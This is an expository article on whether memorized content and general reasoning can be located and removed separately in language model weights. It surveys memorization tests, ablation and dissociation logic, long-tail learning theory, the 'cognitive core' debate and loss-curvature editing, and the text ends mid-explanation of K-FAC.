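# Can memorization and general reasoning be separated and excised in model weights?

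## What memorization and reasoning mean in a trained network

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it learns from its training text is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. With the same weights, a model can recite the opening of a novel, name the capital of France and solve a logic puzzle it has never seen. Recitation raises copyright and privacy problems, so researchers have tried to find out whether it has its own part of the weights, and whether they could delete that part without losing the model's ability to solve puzzles. The answer depends on what counts as memorization and what kind of experiment would show that two abilities are separate.

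### Layers, matrices and components

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can take in information from a noun three sentences earlier. The second part, the feed-forward part or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, summarize earlier findings on what each part does. Some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer)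 locate and copy pieces of the input, while MLPs hold something like key-value pairs, in which a pattern in the input retrieves the content paired with it.

A weight matrix is a grid of weights that turns an input vector into an output vector. Any such matrix is a sum of much simpler matrices, its weight components. Each component responds to a single input direction v and writes along a single output direction u:

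W = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

The coefficient cᵢⱼ gives the strength of the component. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two components, one with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and the other with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first responds only to the sum of the two inputs, and the second only to their difference. Deleting the second component leaves the output for the input (1, 1) at (4, 4), but changes the output for (1, −1) from (2, −2) to (0, 0). If reciting passages relied on components like the second and reasoning relied on components like the first, recitation could be removed without damaging reasoning.

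There are infinitely many ways to split a weight matrix into components, each using a different set of directions. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) choose the directions by loss curvature, which is how fast the model's error grows when its weights move in a given direction.

### Verbatim memorization and its test

The usual test for memorization gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether it continues word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain s immediately after some string p of length k, and the model produces s when prompted with p under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt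 always yields the same output. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context. Other definitions compare models trained with and without a passage, which can take hundreds or thousands of training runs.

Merullo and colleagues use a prefix of 64 tokens and require an exact match on the next 48. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) uses 32 tokens for each, and *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that most studies use prefixes of 30 to 50 tokens. A model that reproduces all 48 tokens has almost certainly stored something, since an exact match of that length in ordinary prose rarely happens by chance.

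Still, the test's boundary is imprecise. One wrong token fails a passage that the model has otherwise memorized, so Merullo and colleagues also report a looser score that accepts a continuation at least 75% correct by edit distance. Greedy decoding can also overstate memorization. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that a greedy continuation may have a tiny total probability. If each of the 48 tokens is the most likely one, with a probability of 60%, the passage passes, but random sampling from the model's probabilities would reproduce it only about twice in a hundred billion tries. The result can also depend on the text before the prefix. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) places either nothing, a related text or an irrelevant document there. Some passages are extractable every time, while others are extractable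 only in some contexts and sit close to whatever threshold the experimenter has set.

An exact match also doesn't show how the model produced the text. Merullo and colleagues count a list of numbers that mostly climb in steps of ten (037, 047, 057 and so on) among the passages memorized by OLMo-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. A model could continue much of that list by adding ten each time.

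### The other abilities

Noise memorization avoids this ambiguity because the experimenter builds the data so that no rule could predict part of it, for instance by giving random labels to some of the training images. Merullo and colleagues randomize the labels of 10% of the training images for a small vision transformer with 86 million parameters. The network can fit those labels only by storing each pairing of image and label.

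Fact recall, also called closed-book question answering, means answering from knowledge in the weights, with no source in the prompt. An open-book task supplies the needed facts in the prompt. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, is normally closed-book, for example, but becomes open-book when the experimenter adds the relevant Wikipedia page to the prompt. Comparing a model's scores on the two versions helps distinguish the loss of stored facts from the loss of the ability to read and answer.

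In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. A typical prompt shows five solved additions and then an unsolved sixth. Reasoning means solving problems whose answers the model must work out from the prompt. Researchers measure it with benchmarks that require different skills. In one task from the benchmark collection BigBench-Hard, the model must evaluate expressions such as "False or not (True) and False". Merullo and colleagues also use Boar Etruscan, an invented language like pig Latin, whose rules appear in the prompt. GSM8K consists of school word problems, which require both a plan and correct arithmetic.

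Many everyday abilities fall between these definitions. Most people know 7 × 8 by heart, for example, and use it as a step in working out products they have never seen. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the work by Merullo and colleagues from the interpretability company Goodfire, draws this comparison with human mental arithmetic. The wording of a sum doesn't show which definition applies either, since *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) finds that a model uses different circuits (sets of cooperating parts) to spell out an expression than to calculate it. Merullo and colleagues categorize arithmetic-heavy benchmarks separately from logical reasoning.

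A model that can supply "Paris" under many phrasings has stored something more general than a sentence, even though a capital city looks memorized because nobody could derive it. A famous quotation, by contrast, is a fixed string, though it appears in many different documents. Merullo and colleagues use a separate test set for quotations, in which the model must supply the last eight tokens.

Proof patterns are even harder to classify as memorization or reasoning. A student who has read a hundred proofs by induction writes the next one partly from memory, filling in a familiar structure with new details. An exact-match test would miss this because the words differ each time. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a model may remember its axioms and rules of inference from training. So when an edited model keeps its score on a logic benchmark, the score alone doesn't show whether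 the edit spared reasoning from scratch or well-practised patterns that very many training texts share.

### Cutting and measuring

The standard way to learn what a part of a network does is to remove it and measure what changes, which is called ablation. The method comes from the study of brain damage. If a skill fails after a lesion, the damaged tissue was in some way necessary for it, which a correlation between activity and skill cannot establish. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* applies this logic to an artificial network, one element at a time. "Removing" a neuron can mean setting its output to zero, fixing it at its average, or replacing it with the value it takes on a different input. Deleting a weight component is less selective because the change applies to every input the model receives.

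Every cut does some general harm, so a fair experiment needs controls. One is a random cut of the same size. Another is to compare methods at similar perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. A perplexity of 19 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. The unedited OLMo-2 7B scores 19.04 on Merullo and colleagues' held-out text. They compare three ways of suppressing recitation at perplexities between 22.49 and 23.59, so that no method looks better just because it damages the model more.

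Perplexity is a coarse check, though, because it averages over all kinds of text. A model can lose a skill that few sentences need without its perplexity changing much. One of the three edited models, with a perplexity of 23.59, responded to many memorized prompts by repeating the word "measure".

### Why one cut is not enough

Suppose a cut to a model's weights halves its fact recall and leaves its logic intact. This doesn't by itself show that the cut hit a store of facts. Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with brain injuries. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, calls this pattern a single dissociation and notes that it may reflect only a difference in how demanding the two tasks are. The psychologist Dan Reisberg, in *Double dissociations*, makes the same objection about two kinds of human memory, one of which might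 be simply "a more fragile version" of the other. The remedy is a double dissociation, a term that Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955, in which a second cut impairs logic and leaves fact recall intact. With invented numbers, the pattern looks like this.

| | Fact recall | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 80% | 80% |
| Cut A | 40% | 78% |
| Cut B | 77% | 45% |
| Random cut of the same size | 78% | 79% |

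The row for cut A could arise even if recall and logic drew on one shared pool of weights. If recall needs 90% of the pool intact and logic needs only 60%, a cut that destroys a fifth of the pool ruins recall and leaves logic unharmed, although no weight belongs to recall alone. The same pool cannot also produce the row for cut B. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) gives a short proof of the general case. The proof assumes that both scores depend on a single quantity and that neither falls when it rises. Recall is higher after cut B than after cut A, so more of the quantity must remain after B. But logic is lower after cut B, so less must remain, which is a contradiction.

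Each ability's score has to be compared across cuts, not with the other ability's score after the same cut. Suppose a light cut to the weights leaves recall at 60% and logic at 70%, while a heavy one leaves recall at 40% and logic at 30%. Each cut appears to spare a different ability, but both scores are lower after the heavy cut, and damage to one shared resource would explain all four scores. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls this apparent separation a resource artefact.

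Bullinaria's simulations also give a reason to expect recall to be more fragile than reasoning. He trained small networks with 100 hidden units on regular items, which followed a shared rule, and irregular items, which had arbitrary answers. Some items of each kind appeared 20 times as often as the rest. When he then removed connections at random, regular items outlasted irregular ones, and frequent items outlasted rare ones. The networks had no separate module for either kind. During training, the weight changes for items that follow a rule add up, while those for arbitrary items partly cancel, so the rule can survive more damage. Facts resemble the irregular items, since nothing in the name "France" implies "Paris", whereas every example that uses a rule of logic reinforces it. These were toy networks with one hidden layer, but they show that a network can lose its facts first even when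 it doesn't store them separately from its rules.

A double dissociation is strong evidence of separate machinery, but not proof. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that one can devise single processes that mimic it, and the cognitive scientist Nick Chater denies that it can establish separate modules at all. Stopping a model from reciting does not require separate modules, however. It requires only an edit that removes enough recall while sparing reasoning, even if no edit does the reverse. If recall is merely more easily damaged than reasoning, removing the last memorized passages may damage reasoning too.

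Fartale and colleagues report that recall and reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can each be impaired with much less effect on the other. Disabling the parts they had linked to recall lowered recall performance by 15% and reasoning performance by 2%. Disabling the parts linked to reasoning lowered recall by 3% and reasoning by 14%, while random cuts of equal size lowered each by 2%. The design is right, but the evidence is thin because the dataset has only 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, so a 15% drop is four or five answers. The paper also places reasoning in the deeper layers, yet the only layers it lists as consistently specialized for reasoning are 1, 2 and 18 out of 28.

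Much larger experiments have tested other pairs of abilities. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they found the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons and replaced their activity with values from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in different domains. Neurons important for language mattered little to formal reasoning, and vice versa. This makes it plausible that a transformer could also keep recall and reasoning separate, but fact recall was not one of the four domains.

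### Locating, removing, improving

Three claims often run together in discussions of this subject, and each needs its own evidence.

The first claim is that memorized content can be located, meaning that some identifiable part of the weights is more active on memorized text than on other text. That part need not be a single place in the network. Goodfire holds that large collections of memorized passages share a region of the spectrum when weight components are sorted by curvature, but leaves open whether memorization lives in a particular layer or attention head. Measuring activity is enough to support the claim that memorized content can be located, without removing any weights.

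When a model no longer recites a passage from one prefix under greedy decoding, the passage has not necessarily been removed. It may come back with a different prompt or after a little more training. Merullo and colleagues do not claim full removal, and they expect that memorized data would tend to resurface after further tuning. Even when a passage has been located, removing it may damage a skill worth keeping, because the same directions may carry both. Unlearning methods, which change a trained model so that it stops producing chosen content, face both difficulties.

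The last claim is that removing memorization makes the model better at something. This requires a score to rise, so keeping 95% of a reasoning score doesn't support it. A small gain may be noise, since a score near 50% on a 250-question test has a sampling error of about three points. Removing memorized wrong labels can improve a network because the labels were a source of error. If a language model's reasoning score rose after it lost true facts, the rise would need another explanation, such as that the facts had been interfering with the reasoning.

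## Three views on whether knowledge can be cut away from reasoning

People who want to separate knowledge from reasoning expect different results. Some AI researchers and writers believe that developers could remove most stored facts from a language model and keep a small core that reasons. Learning theorists have proved that, on some kinds of data, no learner can predict well without memorizing, which suggests that removing facts will make a model perform worse in some ways. Others also want the separation but argue that ordinary training mixes knowledge with reasoning, so developers would have to keep the two apart from the start. One person can hold more than one of these views. For example, Andrej Karpathy, the best-known advocate of a reasoning core, has also explained why ordinary training doesn't produce one.

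### The case for a reasoning core

Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, argued in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict internet text) does two unrelated things. It fills the model with knowledge, and it builds the circuits behind abilities such as in-context learning. Karpathy values the circuits but would drop much of the knowledge, which he says "you don't need or want". He hopes researchers will find ways to remove it and keep a "cognitive core", a model "stripped from knowledge" that still has its problem-solving strategies. According to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core*, he had already described such a model in June 2025, with a few billion weights and running all the time on a personal computer.

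One premise is that facts use up capacity. *A Technique of Pure Reason*, a LessWrong post, holds that most of a language model's parameters probably go to storing facts, and every parameter adds to the cost of training and running the model. Karpathy says models have to be very large because they compress so much junk, such as strings of stock tickers, which he considers typical of pretraining documents. Most of that compression, he told Patel, is "memory work instead of cognitive work". He guesses that a good core needs about a billion parameters, compared with roughly a trillion for the leading models of the time.

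The blogger Sean Goedecke makes the argument with an everyday example in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* When someone asks a model which email in their inbox matters most, the computation also runs through the weights that hold the order of the kings of England. Goedecke also points out how good small models have become. GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, scored around 44% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while a Gemma model with 3 billion scores around 65%. He credits distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. The large model supplies a probability for every candidate next word, which gives the small model far more to learn from than the single next word in ordinary text. Because MMLU includes many questions of plain fact, the smaller model's higher score shows that training has improved but provides little evidence about whether reasoning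 survives when facts are removed.

Another premise is that memorization leads a model to recall when it should reason. Karpathy argues that people have to look for patterns because they are bad at memorizing. A language model can recite a random string after one or two training passes, and he suspects that this stored text interferes with its reasoning. His example comes from nanochat, a small chatbot project with an unusual code base, for which he wrote his own routine to synchronize eight processors. The coding assistants kept trying to replace it with the standard tool that most code on the internet uses. This fits his explanation, but a simpler explanation also fits, which is that the assistants misread the surrounding code. To tell the two apart, someone would have to remove the memorized text from the model and see whether the mistakes stop.

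The last premise is that tools can supply the facts. Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and text in the prompt to working memory. A model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its prompt. *A Technique of Pure Reason* lists existing ways to supply facts, including document retrieval, tool calls and queries to other models. A commenter on the post notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described a similar ideal of a very small, fast model with superhuman reasoning, a trillion-token context and many tools. The post also argues that this approach would help with safety, because if a model has to load its facts from outside, people can read what it loaded, and that record would be harder for the model to fake than a written chain of thought.

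Karpathy wants the core to keep some knowledge. He concedes to Patel that a model could not think in its head if it had to look up everything, so it needs a basic curriculum but can do without the esoteric material. He and his critics therefore disagree partly about how much knowledge is basic.

### The long tail

Successful image classifiers fit 95% to 100% of their training labels, including the wrong ones, while scoring perhaps 50% to 80% on new images. Machine learning courses traditionally treat such memorization as the opposite of learning. They teach that a model that fits every oddity in its training data has overfitted and should do worse on new data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposes instead that these classifiers need to memorize to be as accurate as they can be.

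His definition concerns labels, not recited text. An example's memorization score is the probability that the model labels it correctly across many training runs that include it, minus the probability across many runs that leave it out. A typical photograph of a bee scores near 0, because the model can learn to label it from other bee photographs. An unusual one that the model can label correctly only after training on it scores near 1.

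Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Bird photographs, for example, divide by species, angle and background. A few subpopulations are common and most are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of the data, a pattern called a long tail. In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, it will probably appear again among the next n inputs, and a learner that stored its label will get it right. If it makes up far less, storing the label is unlikely to help. The learner can't distinguish these two cases because it has seen each subpopulation only once.

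One of Feldman's distributions shows how bad the confusion can be. Half of the data comes from 25,000 uncommon cases, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000, and the other half comes from 1.25 billion freak cases, each with a frequency of 1 in 2.5 billion. A training set of n = 50,000 examples will contain about 9,200 uncommon cases that appear once and about 25,000 freak cases that appear once. A learner given the true frequencies could ignore the freak cases with almost no loss of accuracy. Without those frequencies, it has to store all 34,200 labels to be sure of including the 9,200 that matter. Feldman calculates that a learner that fits only half of its training examples from this distribution does more than 13 percentage points worse than the best possible learner.

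The general result is a lower bound on error:

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a case, and E averages over the frequencies that cases might have. The probability that a case with frequency α appears exactly once in n draws is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so by Bayes' rule, averaging α with those weights gives τ₁, the expected frequency of a case that has appeared once. Each such case that the learner gets wrong adds τ₁ to its expected error. The full theorem has similar terms for cases that appeared twice, three times and so on.

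For example, suppose a learner trained on 50,000 examples fails to fit 1,000 one-off cases, each representing 1 in 50,000 future inputs. Its error rises by 1,000 × 1/50,000 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. Real one-off cases add less error on average, because some are outliers that are unlikely to recur. Feldman calculates the average share, τ₁, for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common case is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 possible cases and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000, so the same 1,000 failures add about 0.94 points. But in that setting about 8,500 of the examples, or 17%, are one-offs. In a ten-class problem, guessing at all of them would add about 7 points to a learner's error, when even the best learner has an error of about 15%.

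Ignoring examples seen only once can increase a learner's error, depending on how often different cases occur. Feldman shows that the increase is almost zero if every case is either common or extremely rare, with no frequencies near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. He also extends the bound to noisy labels and to subpopulations of similar but not identical inputs. Noisy labels are worth memorizing as long as the given label is the most likely one. The extension to subpopulations assumes that what a learner memorizes about one example also applies to similar ones.

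An experiment by Arpit and colleagues (2017) poses a problem for this theory. They found that some training techniques make a network much worse at fitting random labels with little effect on its accuracy with real ones, and concluded that learning doesn't need memorization. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly, so they had kept memorizing wherever it helped. He also points to differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much any one example can affect the result. In results he cites from 2017, the same model scored 82.7% on a set of house-number photographs with private training and 92.8% with ordinary training.

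### Taking the memorized examples away

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on the smaller CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images. They then compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it. This avoided retraining without each image in turn, which would have taken millions of runs.

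About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Retraining without them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6 points. So the memorized images contributed more to accuracy than random ones did, but by less than a point.

In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs of images in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs covered 888 of the 10,000 test images. When they retrained without the training images in those pairs, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. Most of those test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts.

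Some of this is an artefact of CIFAR-100, which has many near-duplicates and shots from the same photo session. The strongest pairs are almost always of this kind, but fewer than a fifth of the pairs are that strong, and the rest mostly show similar but separate scenes. A more important limit here is that Feldman and Zhang removed images and trained again. They showed that the network benefits from having seen a rare example, but not what would happen if the trace of that example were cut out of a trained network.

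### Storing whole examples

Language models store entire passages, which contain much more information than a label. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks a good learner has to do something similar.

One of their tasks is a simplified form of next-word prediction. Each subpopulation has a hidden string of d random bits. A training example names the subpopulation and gives the start of its string, cut off at a random point, and the learner has to predict the next bit. Suppose it has seen one string once, up to position 700. A later question may stop anywhere before that, so the learner needs all 700 bits, although any single question will use only one. For the noise-free version with one string, the bound on what it must retain is roughly

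(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

where (d + 1)/2 is the average length of an example, ε is how far the learner's error may exceed the best possible, and h is the binary entropy function, which is close to 0 when ε is small. With d = 1,000 and ε at one percentage point, the learner must keep about 430 bits out of 500.

In the other task, the examples in each cluster share a few fixed features, and the rest are random. When the training set contains only one example from a cluster, a learner can't tell which features are fixed, so it is safest to remember them all. Brown and colleagues prove that near-optimal learners must encode a constant fraction of everything in the training set, most of it irrelevant. They also trained simple classifiers on synthetic data like this, and an attacker who could only query the classifiers recovered, on average, over 97% of the bits of these single examples.

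Models need to memorize less when they have more data. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) shows how quickly this need falls. It counts only excess memorization, which is what the model retains about its training examples beyond what they reveal about the underlying pattern. For clusters with a bell-curve shape, the excess falls roughly as d/n, where n is now the number of examples per cluster, so a model with ten examples per cluster needs about a tenth of the excess memorization it would need with one. For the task with fixed and random features, each extra example cuts the excess by a factor of about four.

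Feldman and colleagues connect this to language models by treating next-token prediction as classification, where contexts with similar meanings form clusters, many with very few members. A person's birthplace may appear in only one or two documents, while the pattern "if A then B; A; therefore B" appears in countless ones. If most reasoning patterns are that common, the theory implies that models memorize rare facts heavily and rules of inference very little, which advocates of the cognitive core could welcome.

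Brown and colleagues, however, assume that subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for natural language. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such theorems apply to typical datasets.

### What the theorem does not show

Feldman's theorem concerns the accuracy of single predictions on data like the training data, and does not model planning or multi-step inference. A learner that loses the facts that appeared only once in its training data will do worse on questions about an obscure river, but the proof does not imply that it will do worse on a logic puzzle whose facts are all in the prompt.

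The gap also allows the opposite conclusion. Some problem-solving methods are as rare as obscure facts, and a trick may appear in only one proof. If a model can use that trick only because it memorized the proof, deleting the memory would damage its reasoning. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) partly supports this view by arguing that memorized rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of features. Combining features is closer to reasoning than labeling birds is, but it is still far from a multi-step argument.

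The theorem also doesn't require the memory to be stored in the weights used for reasoning, because it applies to everything a learning algorithm outputs. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which keeps the whole training set and answers with the label of the closest stored example, satisfies the theorem's requirements perfectly. A small reasoning model attached to a searchable database could satisfy them too. The theorem rules out a system that has no access to rare cases, but nobody proposes such a system. A critic needs a different argument to show that a reasoning core cannot get its facts from outside.

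### Knowing what to look up

That argument starts from the fact that a search needs a query. Suppose a patient on a cholesterol drug mentions drinking a lot of grapefruit juice. A doctor who knows that some foods change how the body handles drugs will check the combination. Without that knowledge, the doctor has no reason to search even the best library, because nothing in the conversation marks the juice as relevant.

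Goedecke makes a related point, that people learn a technique from concrete examples and generalize it only after much practice. Those examples may be "load-bearing", so that a model without them loses the technique too. He adds that larger models seem to form broader concepts (such as "animal" where a small model has only "dog"), and that a small core may have no room for them. He sets out the case for the core but ends up doubting that anyone will disentangle reasoning from "the web of concrete facts that are the objects of reasoning".

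Karpathy's picture depends on a model that recognizes when it doesn't know something and looks it up. Small models are bad at judging what they know, according to *Evolve* (2026), which describes a system that pairs a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with an external store of facts. For this reason, its designers rejected letting the model answer from memory and consult the store only when it judged its own knowledge insufficient. Instead, they made every factual question go through the store.

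*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) treats the same judgment as a skill that training can supply. Its method, FLYBY, trains a small model to reason first and to query an external model when it lacks a fact. The small model chooses whether to send a query, what to put in it, and how powerful and expensive a model to send it to. The external model receives only the query, not the problem, so the small model can write a useful query only if it already has enough knowledge. This makes the relevance argument a claim about how much knowledge reasoning needs. A core needs general knowledge of which kinds of things are relevant to which others, and it is an open question whether that knowledge takes up a small part of a model or most of it.

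### Why separation may have to start in training

In July 2024, more than a year before the Patel interview, Karpathy wrote a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his site. He wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. In the sentence "Everest is 8,849 meters high and K2 is 8,611, so Everest is 238 meters higher," for example, a model has to recall a fact to predict 8,611 and subtract to predict 238. Training penalizes errors on both numbers in the same way and adjusts the same weights to reduce them, so nothing pushes the two abilities into different weights.

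Karpathy concluded that models must grow before they can shrink, because large models are needed to rewrite the training data so that it teaches thinking with less trivia. In 2025 he proposed much the same approach, using capable models to narrow the pretraining data to its cognitive parts and then distilling a small model. So although he speaks of removing knowledge, he recommends building a new model. The curvature edit is more ambitious because it attempts to cut facts out of an existing model's weights.

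*A Technique of Pure Reason* likewise says that developers build models that memorize "largely because we don't know how not to". A commenter there thinks that pure reasoning would have to be part of the pretraining design, and suggests two ways to do it. The trainer could supply the facts needed to predict each passage alongside the passage itself. Memorizing those facts would then bring no reward, so training would favor storing strategies more. The trainer could also change the loss. The standard loss rewards a model for giving every plausible next word its correct probability, which takes a great deal of knowledge. A loss that required just one good continuation would take less. The comment offers no experiments for either method.

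*Digital Metabolism* (2026) also describes reasoning and facts as overlapping within shared MLP weights, which it calls parameter entanglement, but it instead tries to extract a pure logic core from a trained model by unlearning. *HRM-Text* (2026) gives an early sign that training can shift the balance between reasoning and factual knowledge. It reports strong mathematics scores from a compact model trained on only 40 billion unique tokens, few of them chosen for factual content.

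A side experiment by Feldman and Zhang suggests how deep the mixing goes, at least in an image network. They trained a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything but the last layer, and retrained that layer on thousands of random subsets. If the last layer did the memorizing, leaving an image out of its training should have made the network forget the label. Only 38 images had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already learned to represent the rare images close to others of the same class. Memorization was therefore part of how this network represented images, and replacing the final layer could not remove it. It might still occupy its own directions within the frozen layers, which this experiment could not detect.

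### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions that experiments on weights can address.

- Do weights carry a general mark of memorized content? Nobody can list every fact in a model, so anyone who wants to cut knowledge out of finished weights needs some measurable property that memorized material shares, whatever it is about. If training mixes knowledge and reasoning thoroughly, any such mark should be faint or should pick out useful skills as well. Feldman's theorem has no bearing on this, since it doesn't concern how a network stores anything.

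- Do cuts spare reasoning? The cognitive-core argument predicts that open-book tasks will survive a cut that ruins fact recall. If Goedecke's load-bearing examples are real, reasoning should decline along with the facts, perhaps first on problems that need rare techniques.

- Do cuts help reasoning? Karpathy's suspicion that memory distracts a model implies that some reasoning scores should rise after a cut. The argument from capacity implies no such thing, because deleting facts from a finished model frees up space that the model cannot use until someone trains it further.

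- Does separation need special training? If a cut to an ordinary model removes most recall and leaves reasoning whole, it does not. If every such cut does damage, and models trained to keep facts elsewhere reason well without them, then the mixing comes from the way developers train models now, and reasoning itself doesn't require it.

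## How loss curvature is used to find and remove memorized content

Merullo and colleagues propose loss curvature as a general marker of memorized content. They split a weight matrix into components, estimate each component's curvature over a large sample of text, and delete those with the lowest curvature. After this edit, OLMo-2 7B reproduced almost none of the memorized passages in their test set. The method grew out of earlier work on individual training examples, which had linked memorization to high curvature rather than low.

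### Sharp around a single example

Suppose a model's error rises by ½hx² when a quantity it depends on, such as a weight or the brightness of a pixel, changes by a small amount x. The number h is the curvature. A change of 0.1 raises the error by 0.005 if h is 1, and by 0.5 if h is 100.

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured curvature around individual training images. They changed each image's pixels slightly at random, recorded how much the gradient of the error changed, and averaged the result over training. In one test they mislabeled 1% of a set of handwritten digits and trained an image classifier, ResNet18, until it fitted every label. The mislabeled digits had some of the highest curvatures in the set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a mislabeled image had a higher curvature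 than a correctly labeled one 97.4% of the time when 1% of the labels were wrong, and 92.9% of the time when 10% were. The curvatures, which required training only one network, also broadly matched the memorization scores that Feldman and Zhang had computed by training thousands.

A theorem by Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, helps explain the match. Under assumptions about how stable training is and how well the model generalizes, it bounds Feldman's memorization score for an example i:

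memorization of i ≤ (average curvature around i) / L + c

Here L is the largest possible loss, and c depends on the training procedure but not on the example. The bound means that an example with low curvature cannot have a memorization score much above c, but one with high curvature need not be memorized. The link is even weaker in image generators. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that average curvature tracks how much a model memorizes overall, but a single image's curvature poorly predicts how often the model copies it.

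Both classifier studies changed the pixels and kept the weights fixed. Merullo and colleagues treat this difference as unimportant for their argument. A layer multiplies its input by its weights, so a change to either can disrupt a finely tuned output. But curvature around an image can only be used to rank images, so deleting something from a network requires measuring curvature along directions in its weights.

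### Flat on average

Suppose moving a model's weights in direction A changes the loss on only one of 10,000 training passages, with a curvature of 100, while moving them in direction B changes the loss on every passage, with a curvature of 1. For the one passage that A affects, the curvature is 100 times larger along A than along B. Averaged over all 10,000 passages, the curvature along A is 100/10,000 = 0.01, which is 100 times smaller than the average of 1 along B.

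This reversal is the central idea of the method. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, write it as a formula. The Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to each direction in its weights, is an average over the examples x in a dataset D:

F = (1/|D|) × Σ Fₓ

The curvature along a direction that only one example uses therefore shrinks by a factor of |D|, the number of examples, while the curvature along a direction that all of them share does not shrink. The average dilutes the sharp directions of individual examples, which Merullo and colleagues describe as largely canceling. Strictly, they cannot cancel, because no example can make a negative contribution to the Fisher information.

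Average curvature measures how widely the training data use a direction, so the method should work poorly on memorized text that is common and on useful techniques that are rare. If one passage in 100 used direction A, its average curvature would be 1, the same as B's. A text that appears in thousands of training documents may therefore not look flat, while a useful technique that few passages need will look as flat as a memorized phone number.

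### Estimating the curvature of a whole matrix

A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs, roughly the size found in a 7-billion-parameter model, has 44 million weights. Its exact Fisher information matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or about two quadrillion numbers. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, approximates this matrix with about 137 million numbers.

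It does so by looking separately at what enters the matrix and what the loss does with the output. For a single token, let a be the vector going into the matrix, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector coming out. The gradient for the weights is then gaᵀ. Along a component uvᵀ, which reads from direction v and writes to direction u, that gradient has size (uᵀg)(vᵀa). The Fisher information is the average of its square, and K-FAC approximates the average of a product by the product of two averages:

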